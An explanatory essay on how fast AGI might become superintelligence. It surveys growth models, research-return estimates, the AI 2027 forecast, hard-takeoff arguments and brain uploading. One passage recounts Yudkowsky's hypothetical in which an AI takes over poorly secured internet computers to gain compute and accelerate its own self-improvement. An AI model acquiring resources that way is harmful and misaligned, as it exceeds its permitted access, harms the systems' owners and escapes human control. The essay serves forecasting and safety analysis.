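# From AGI to superintelligence: how fast it could happen, and why the timing of human uploading matters

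## What it would mean for AGI to become superintelligence quickly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, including AI research, about as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff is the period between the two. Forecasts of its length range from months to decades, and much of the disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers in which 53% gave at least even odds to a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

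None of these terms has a single agreed meaning. The physicist Mark Gubrud first used "AGI" in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence in practically any operation that needs it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Current definitions differ in how capable a system must be. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, places AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The median human cannot do AI research, so arguments about takeoff usually need a higher standard, that of a skilled professional.

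Superintelligence is even harder to define. Genewein and colleagues describe it as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), suggests a system as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Forecasters who agree on every technical fact can therefore disagree about how long the takeoff would last, because they define superintelligence differently.

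The meaning of "fast" has also shifted. *Superintelligence 6* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scheme, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The takeoff that forecasters now consider a real possibility would take months, up to about a year. That is fast in practical terms, though it is moderate in Bostrom's scheme.

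The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing nearly all the work of improving AI to AI doing all of it, even if the gains soon fade. In that sense it has already begun. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet". An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that progress keeps accelerating. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "intelligence explosion" more narrowly, only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

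Today's systems exceed the AGI baseline in some respects and fall short of it in others. In 2026, AI systems proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an external force acts on the fluid, and produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum speed-ups. But Genewein and colleagues note that current models struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments. They also list continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills from experience without losing old ones, among the ingredients still missing for AGI.

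### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion. It has four steps:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
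4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and so on, until human intelligence is left far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

The second and third steps nearly follow from the definition, but the fourth needs another assumption, because a machine's ability to design a better machine does not show that each further improvement will be as large or as easy as the one before. Chalmers calls this assumption the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it might fail, a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, but the next generation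 gains only 5%, the one after that 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the gains compound to only about 21% however many generations follow, so the series never reaches superintelligence.

Besides diminishing returns, the thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit not far above the human level, or if more intelligent systems are not much better at design. Chalmers thinks the thesis is the most promising target for an opponent, but he points out that Good's conclusion doesn't require all of it. It is enough that improvement continues at a sufficient rate for a limited number of steps, say a hundred, within one family of systems.

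In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence rises equals the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). Recursive self-improvement increases the effort, but if the difficulty grows faster, progress slows even though the researchers are getting smarter. Cunningham and colleagues note that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort. But a better AI system, unlike a better crop variety, adds to the supply of researchers in its own field, so the record of other industries cannot alone show whether AI progress would slow.

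### What an AGI could do that one person could not

An AGI as capable as a single skilled researcher would still differ from that researcher in ways that affect the speed of takeoff.

An AGI could do the work of many researchers at once. Training a human expert takes decades, and the next expert has to start from the beginning. A computer can copy an AI system exactly, including its memory of everything it has done, and can start, pause and resume the copies as needed. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running one, so a company that had just trained an automated researcher would have the hardware to run many copies of it.

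An AGI could also run faster. More computing power can speed up a chain of reasoning or let the system explore many lines of thought in parallel, and current language models already take in several books in seconds. Copies of one AI system can also share what they learn directly, by exchanging records of their experience or even pooling the numerical adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings. People have to put a lesson into words, which a colleague then has to read and absorb.

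Genewein and colleagues therefore conclude that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, would be hard to distinguish from superintelligence, even if no single copy were smarter than a human. This is plausible for work that divides easily into parts. It is less certain for other work, because human organisations gain much of their strength from members who know different things, and Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a large group of near-identical systems could gain in this way. Systems that think faster than people would also still have to wait for the results of experiments.

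### Three loops through which AI could improve AI

Good wrote about machines designing machines, but AI progress has several sources that advance at very different speeds. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops.

In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and data used in training, and the methods for getting more out of a model after training. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Better chips make it possible to train better AI and run more of it, and that AI then designs better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and operate the factories, so the number of chips grows as well as their quality.

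The authors expect AI to take over software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can observe their own workflows and generate the data needed to automate them. Chip research is more varied, depends on physical experiments, and relies on expertise passed from master to apprentice inside other companies. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

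Each loop also has a built-in delay, which the table lists alongside the authors' estimates of whether progress would accelerate after full automation. Their test is whether doubling a loop's inputs more than doubles its output. If it does, the next doubling arrives sooner than the last.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new leading model | About 50% |
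| Chip technology | Many months, to fit the technology into factories and print a stock of new chips | About 65% alone, 75% together with software |
| Chip production | Years, to build new factories | About 80% alone, 90% together with software and chip technology |

These percentages are the authors' judgements, and they exclude obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The figure for software is the lowest because estimates of its returns fall on both sides of the threshold. The figure for production is the highest because, if robots can build robots and everything that robots need, twice as many robots can build twice as many, and any improvement in their design makes growth accelerate.

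So the slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate, and the fastest is the least certain to. If better software is enough, an intelligence explosion could happen entirely on existing chips, and takeoff could conceivably take less than a year. If it also requires better chips, takeoff would be slower. Davidson and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's sales that producing as many new AI chips as the world already has would take around 12 months. An explosion that depended on new factories would take even longer, although it might eventually go further. A fast takeoff therefore depends mainly on the software loop.

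### Why there is no agreed unit of intelligence

Researchers can measure a program's efficiency by how much computing power it needs to reach a given result. Intelligence has no comparable unit, so it is surprisingly difficult to say how much smarter one system is than another.

People disagree about how to measure intelligence. Most benchmarks record the share of a set of tasks that a system completes, whereas the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new abilities. Ord points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, the ranking would not show how much more intelligent one system is than another.

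His example is chess, where programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 100 points a year, its odds of winning are ten to one after four years, a hundred to one after eight, and a thousand to one after twelve. Progress in the same games is linear when measured in Elo and exponential when measured in the odds of winning.

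Claims about an intelligence explosion depend on how intelligence is measured, because progress that accelerates on one reasonable scale may be steady or slowing on another. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which Good's argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He therefore considers particular abilities instead of general intelligence. If programming skill helps a system build better programmers, that skill can grow as each system builds the next, and other abilities will grow to the extent that they correlate with it. Whether scientific ability correlates with programming skill is a separate question from whether wisdom does.

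Recent economic models instead track efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. This makes the mathematics tractable, but Ord observes that such models describe an explosion of labour and do not model the growth of intelligence itself.

Tests that compare AI with people avoid some of these problems up to the human level. Burnell and colleagues propose scoring systems on ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, by the percentage of a representative sample of adults that each system outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* uses a similar division into ten domains and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. Such scales can measure how close a system is to AGI but not how far it has gone past it, because a system that outperforms everyone in the sample has reached the top of the scale. A forecast of superintelligence is easier to check if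 it names tasks and dates.

### Uploading

Whole brain emulation, or uploading, is a conceivable alternative to machine learning as a route to a human-level digital mind. It means scanning a particular person's brain in enough detail to run a working model of it on a computer. The emulated person is called an upload. An upload could in principle be copied and sped up like any other program, but it would start with the abilities and character of the person scanned. Chalmers notes that emulation alone does not lead beyond human intelligence, because past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain. Uploads running on fast hardware or in large groups might still hasten superintelligence. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, think people would probably soon modify uploads into superintelligences, or uploads would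 evolve into them, so they treat the choice of the first person to upload as a safety question.

This leaves two questions: how quickly AGI would become superintelligence, and whether uploads could arrive before superintelligence does. The answers depend on each other. If takeoff lasts only months, uploading technology would have to be nearly ready when AGI arrives for uploads to come first. If it lasts decades, AGI-level researchers could help develop uploading.

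## The case that automated AI research leads to superintelligence within about a year

The case for a takeoff of about a year rests on the software loop, in which each gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to a wide audience in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that soon after AI could do the job of an AI researcher, companies would have enough chips to run the equivalent of about a hundred million researchers, day and night. Algorithms had been improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. Aschenbrenner thought the automated workforce could fit ten years of such progress, a factor of about 100,000, into a year or less. Research would have to go ten times faster with a workforce many thousands of times larger than any laboratory's present staff, so the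 forecast would hold even if most of the extra labour were wasted.

Researchers have since tried to quantify the two factors in this argument: the growth of the automated workforce and the increasing difficulty of the research.

### The growth model

Eth and Davidson begin *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fizzles out.

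Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers write them in a month and a half, and if the difficulty keeps rising at that rate, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the workforce doubles every time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

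The general version is an equation that economists use for technological progress:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given stock of chips can do, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) accounts for new ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, a workforce of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. The larger β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as software improves.

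Automation changes the equation in four steps:

1. Before automation, L depends on how many people the field can hire. Afterwards the researchers are programs, so L equals the computing power that runs them multiplied by their efficiency: L = compute × A.
2. Substituting this into the equation gives dA/dt = δ · compute^λ · A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · compute^λ · A^(λ−β).
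4. If the stock of chips stays the same, only the last factor changes. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

Progress therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when the ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio, the returns to research, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it from the record of human research, before any automation.

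Ord uses the letter r differently, for the exponent 1+λ−β. That exponent exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so r > 1 is the same condition in both notations, but the values of r differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 in Forethought's notation and 1.1 in Ord's.

Eth and Davidson give two reasons for this form of equation. Researchers find the easier ideas first, so steady progress takes more and more effort, and each idea tends to improve software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. A similar model can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant through the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. The evidence that AI software follows the same pattern is mostly indirect. Eth and Davidson say the equation is one of the more likely places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

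### A worked example

Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes one month. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. The table shows how long ten doublings take for three pairs of exponents, and how long they would take if the first took only half a month.

| Exponents | r | Length of the tenth doubling | Ten doublings, starting at one month | Ten doublings, starting at half a month |
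|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | 1.2 | About 0.5 months | About 7.5 months | About 3.7 months |
| λ = β | 1 | 1 month | 10 months | 5 months |
| λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 | 0.83 | About 1.9 months | About 14 months | About 7 months |

In the first row, progress accelerates, and under the formula efficiency would become infinite after about 15 months. In the last row, progress slows, yet a thousandfold gain takes only twice as long. Over a finite range, the starting speed matters as much as whether r exceeds 1. A slowing process that starts at half a month per doubling finishes in 7 months, slightly ahead of an accelerating one that starts at a month.

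The value of r affects the length of takeoff more when more doublings separate AGI from superintelligence, and nobody knows how many do. Thirty doublings, a roughly billionfold gain, take 13 months in the first row and eight years in the last, if the first doubling takes one month in both.

Eth and Davidson make a similar point about a fizzle. Their calculation leaves out duplicated work, so progress speeds up or slows down more sharply. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about thirty times more efficient in a little under a year. They think this is perhaps close to the current yearly gain from software and new hardware combined, but it would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

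### Estimating r from past research

The best data on r come from image recognition. The research group Epoch found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch compared this with the growth in the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. The same kind of analysis gave central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by a 7% yearly growth in programmers and computer science graduates, which gives about 4. They advise particular caution with that figure.

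These numbers mostly leave out software improvements that researchers make after the main training run, such as better prompting or tools, and they exclude abilities that earlier systems lacked altogether. Eth and Davidson think each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two, so their best guess for recent research is between 1 and 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more computing power for experiments, and that growth would stop if the stock of chips stayed the same.

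Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), turn the same evidence into a single central estimate. They start from Epoch's 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times:

1. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable systems.
2. They raise it to about 4 for improvements after the main training run.
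3. They lower it to about 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing.
4. They lower it to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up.
5. They lower it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software approaches its limits.

Only Davidson and Houlden's starting figure is a measurement of the quantity they want, and it comes from image recognition rather than language models. The rest is judgement, informed by evidence of varying quality. For the first adjustment, small machine learning experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They choose 2. Using 1.7 and changing nothing else would have made their final estimate about 1.0, which is the threshold. They acknowledge the uncertainty by letting r range from 0.4 to 3.6, which puts the chance of acceleration at about 60%.

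### How much progress would fit into a year

To forecast a whole takeoff, Davidson and Houlden extend the growth model so that research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, weighted equally. Better software increases only labour, so this halves the strength of the feedback loop. In their central case, λ is 0.6, so the effective exponent on labour is 0.3. With β at 0.25, r is 1.2.

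They then simulate many possible takeoffs, each with values drawn at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (r) at full automation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research pace when the workforce doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

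The initial speed-up depends on what counts as full automation. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the person and think 30 times faster, which raises research labour 900-fold. In a survey, five current or former employees of leading AI companies gave answers implying that software progress would be about 10 times faster when they estimated the total directly, and 28 times faster when they estimated each source of improvement separately. The growth model gives a speed-up of 15 times, because having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times faster and having them think 30 times faster speeds it up a further 5.5 times. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

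They estimate the limits by starting with the human brain. They put a lifetime of human learning at roughly 10^24 calculations and suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28. Matching the brain's efficiency would then be a gain of four orders of magnitude, and they allow for two to six. They add another four to ten for improving on the brain, because it receives little data for its size, spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research, and has physical constraints that software doesn't. They call this input a massive uncertainty. Effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by software efficiency, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as one year of progress. As software approaches the limit, r falls steadily to zero.

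In 57% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress fit into one year, and in 18% more than ten years do. Davidson and Houlden round these to 60% and 20%. They put the chance of three years of progress within four months at about 40%. A year of progress here means a year's advance at recent rates from all sources, including more chips. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of this progress, so six years' worth of software advances count as three years of progress.

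That conversion shows how much the result depends on the initial speed-up. Fitting three years of progress into one requires software research to run six times faster than today on average, and the range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of a value above six. Fitting ten years into one requires a factor of twenty, and the same range gives a 17% chance of exceeding that. Both probabilities are nearly the same as the simulated ones, which suggests that runs with acceleration and runs with slowdown roughly cancel out. Someone who doubts that r exceeds 1 could therefore still accept three years of progress in one, while someone who expects an initial speed-up of only two or three would need strong acceleration to reach the same conclusion.

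In a variant where AI gradually speeds up research in the years before full automation, the chance of three years of progress in one year is almost unchanged, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to that variant starting with higher returns and more distant limits.

Three years of progress may not be enough for superintelligence. It took about three years to go from GPT-2 to the first version of ChatGPT, and another three to reach OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think a comparable advance from systems that already match the best AI researchers would produce AI that is significantly superhuman in many broad domains. For a larger advance, they use an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold rise in effective compute, or six years of progress, could turn 30,000 expert-level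 systems thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. So the 60% figure is the probability of a very fast year of progress, and the probability of superintelligence within that year is lower on any demanding definition.

### The takeoff in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in less than a year. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimate how long each step would take human researchers working without AI help, with no growth in the computing power used for training, and then divide that time by the speed-up that AI would provide. They do not rely on economic trends.

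| Milestone | Median date, if the first arrives in March 2027 | Speed-up of software research | Time to the next milestone for humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: does the best human coder's work, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the same for all AI research | July 2027 | 25 times | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 times | 95 years |
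| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task | April 2028 | 2,000 times | None |

The four years of human work between the first two milestones take about four months, because the speed-up rises from 5 to 25 times over that period. The next 19 years of work also take about four months, and the last 95 years take two months. These figures are medians, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

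Most of the later speed-up comes from research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. A superhuman coder might write experiment code a hundred times faster, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expect it to speed up research overall only fivefold, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. They answer the objection that the slowest step must limit the whole process by arguing that a system that chooses experiments ten times more valuable makes research ten times more productive, even if each experiment takes as long as before.

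To estimate how much taste matters, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The median answer was that a company would progress 6.25 times faster if all its researchers were as good as its best than if they were all as good as its average. Taste alone accounted for a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the superintelligent AI researcher as two steps above the best human, each as large as the step from the average researcher to the best. Two factors of 3.25 multiply to about 10, which raises the speed-up from 25 to 250. The calculation applies eight people's opinions about differences between humans to systems far outside the human range.

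The 19 years rest on similar reasoning. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that automating an average researcher at a leading company takes about ten years of research at the 2025 pace, and that automating the best takes five more. Those five years raise cumulative effort by half and research speed about fivefold, which implies an r of about 4. The next step is twice as large, so cumulative effort has to grow by half twice more, which takes 19 years. If the five-year guess were ten years instead, r would be about 2.3 and the next step would take 60 years, more than three times as long.

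An r of 4 is well above Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, mainly because of a disagreement about how to measure software progress. Most data shows how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland would instead measure how much more computing power an old algorithm would need to match a new result, which they think could be far larger. In their example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still never play as well as the top chess programs. If some abilities are out of reach for older methods, efficiency data understates what research achieves. But little historical data exists for measuring progress this way, so a higher r currently rests on intuition. Davidson and Houlden estimate that their own model gives only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than AI 2027's median.

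### How the authors revised their forecast

In December 2025 the group replaced its forecast with a new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts with the "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, and simulates how research taste and computing power grow from there. To estimate how quickly taste improves, the group looked at how fast AI systems had moved from the bottom to the top of the human range on other measures.

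The new model's median takeoff is slower than AI 2027's, though it gives a 38% chance of one as fast. In the median simulation, if only research taste were improving, each doubling of the speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before, whereas in the AI 2027 model each took about 30% less time than the one before. Growth in computing power and better coding can still make takeoff fast.

Lifland made his own forecast slightly faster than the model's because he expects automation of chip research and production to speed up progress. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year, and a 60% chance within three. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he put the median at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten. Kokotajlo also moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones.

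Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The model now includes the time needed to train new systems, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste, based on a forthcoming test, which makes such takeoffs more likely.

So although the authors' median was once a takeoff of a year or less, by the end of 2025 Lifland thought one that fast was less likely than not. It is still well within the range he takes seriously.

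### Whether the models are too precise for their inputs

One objection is that equations and simulations make guesses look like measurements. The estimates of the speed-ups, the distance to the limits and the value of taste come largely from small surveys and personal judgement, and running thousands of simulations does not make them more reliable.

The forecasts supply some evidence for the objection. The AI Futures Project says that better modelling of automation changed its forecasters' views more than new data did. They found that their earlier model of when a superhuman coder would arrive didn't properly account for diminishing returns to software research, and that a programming error had made early AI systems look too helpful. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, criticises the replacement model on similar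 grounds. METR found that one poorly known parameter could move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter concerns when takeoff begins, not how long it lasts, but there is even less evidence about takeoff itself.

The forecasters concede most of the premise. Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among their model's limitations and put little faith in its specific numbers. In a December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland say their takeoff forecast relies substantially on intuition because there is too little evidence to do without it. They defend the exercise by arguing that anyone with a view about takeoff is already guessing at the same quantities. A model makes the guesses visible, shows which of them matter most, and lets critics replace them. Both groups put their models online so that readers can enter their own values. The AI Futures Project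 also judges that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone.

The public criticism that followed AI 2027 offers some support for this defence. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues corrected their timelines model after a critic who writes as titotal found real problems in it, though he rejected titotal's arguments against making such forecasts at all. Nobody could have found those errors in an unexplained hunch. But a guess can be explained openly and still be inaccurate, so the percentages are best read as the consequences of stated assumptions. A better estimate of the initial speed-up would do most to narrow the range for a single year. For longer periods, r and the distance to the limits matter more. Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff speeds during 2026, and thought that disagreements about how to model a takeoff mattered more for now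 than the parameter values.

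## The case that a new kind of AI passes from weak to superhuman in one step

People who forecast a takeoff within about a year usually assume that AI is hard to improve and gets harder, but that a vast automated workforce will make up for this. An older argument is that some way of building AI, perhaps one nobody has found yet, is easy to improve all the way from unimpressive to superhuman. A little ordinary research would then be enough, without the automated workforce. In Bostrom's terms, takeoff would be fast because recalcitrance is low, even if optimization power is modest.

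The best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), he describes several possible causes of a sudden jump and treats recursive self-improvement as the largest. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, gives recursive self-improvement a smaller role because he thinks the important part of the jump will be over by the time an AI is good enough to speed up AI research.

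### Humans and chimpanzees

The argument starts from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, by Yudkowsky's figure, and their brains have similar anatomy, though the human brain is three to four times larger. Yet chimpanzees use sticks and stones as tools, while humans have built rockets. If modest changes to a brain made that much difference, a few final adjustments to an AI might also turn a fair design into an extraordinary one. Yudkowsky compares this to a machine that becomes far more powerful once it has its last gear.

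He considers this only a light suggestion. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many adaptations to build up, and no gear can literally have been missing, because natural selection works on animals that already function. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), he guesses that modelling other individuals improved self-modelling, which supported language, which gave rise to politics, which rewarded outwitting rivals. If the last changes helped the brain to model or control itself, AI might jump when it gains the same ability, but he would expect no such jump if they mainly made our ancestors more curious.

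Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for inventing technology or doing science, so simple changes could have made them much better at both. Once selection began to favour those abilities, they improved quickly because many easy gains remained. AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should pick up the easy gains as they go. Christiano adds that humans' advantage over chimpanzees is much smaller at the things chimpanzees evolved to do.

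This considerably weakens the analogy for any kind of AI that companies are already working hard to improve. It weakens the analogy less for a design that few people are working on, because nobody would have made the easy improvements yet.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap comes from individual intelligence. In *New report* (2013), an outline of a longer paper, Yudkowsky asks how much of it came instead from a one-time gain in the human lineage, when people became able to accumulate knowledge. If accumulation explains most of the gap, language models have already had much of the benefit, since they learn from humanity's written record, but AI could still repeat the jump if individual intelligence explains most of it. The longer paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), proposes that each side write down a curve for the returns on investment in intelligence and state which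 historical observations would refute it.

Human evolution also suggests that many skills could arrive together. Our ancestors were never selected for their ability to do orbital mechanics or molecular biology, yet people learned both with the same brain. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, argued in a 2022 essay, *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, that an AI's capabilities would at some point generalise in the same way, far beyond the tasks it had trained on. Engineering, persuasion and AI research would then improve at about the same time. Yudkowsky and Soares presented their views to general readers in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though their case that superintelligence would be lethal does not depend on a sudden jump.

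### Hardware waiting for a better algorithm

If the computers needed to run a new algorithm already exist, people could run it on a large scale as soon as somebody found it. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang. The algorithm would spread slowly if people had to build the computers first.

Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that runs on a cluster of a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. The AI then obtains 10,000 times as much computing power by renting computers or taking over poorly secured ones on the internet. Even if this makes the AI only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty. Each later improvement also takes effect on all the new hardware, which makes it more likely to lead to further improvements. He compares the process to piling up uranium, where the pile sustains a chain reaction above a certain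 size even though the neutrons behave as they did before.

Hominid brains grew about fivefold over roughly five million years, whereas a program could conceivably spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Yudkowsky takes the hominid record as evidence that larger brains gave good returns, but he thinks improvements in the brain's "software" mattered far more. So the comparison supports large gains from hardware only for an AI whose algorithms are already good enough to use it.

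He also points out that neurons fire about 100 times a second, while the processors of 2008 performed about two billion steps a second. The brain makes up for this by doing a great deal in parallel. An algorithm that made better use of a computer's speed might think much faster than a person, even if the computer had less total computing power than a brain.

In 2008 almost none of the world's hardware ran advanced AI. A leading AI company now fills whole data centres with its models, so such a model would gain proportionally much less by spreading to other computers. The overhang argument therefore applies best to a new method that needs far less computing power than current ones.

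### Byrnes's brain-like AI

Byrnes expects such a method. He thinks language models get most of their abilities by imitation, since they learn to predict text from tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth of data. In his view, the human brain relies mainly on reinforcement learning, which is learning from rewards, and on planning with an internal model of the world. He expects somebody to work out or reinvent the brain's method, probably in 5 to 25 years, and calls the result brain-like AGI. His case for a sudden takeoff has four premises:

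1. **A more capable learning algorithm exists.** People invented language, science and a global economy without any outside source of training data, and Byrnes doubts that language models could do the same.
2. **It is fairly simple.** Its design has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm.
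3. **It needs little computing power.** He guesses that training would take a thousandth of what the largest language models used in 2022, and that the result could run at human speed on something like one gaming graphics card.
4. **Most of the research comes before anybody is impressed.** A language model can be useful early because it repeats what people have written. A system that learns for itself has to master language and reasoning before it can do anything that language models cannot.

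Byrnes illustrates the last premise with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it strongly superhuman takes very little more. He guesses that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. By his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in *AI 2027*.

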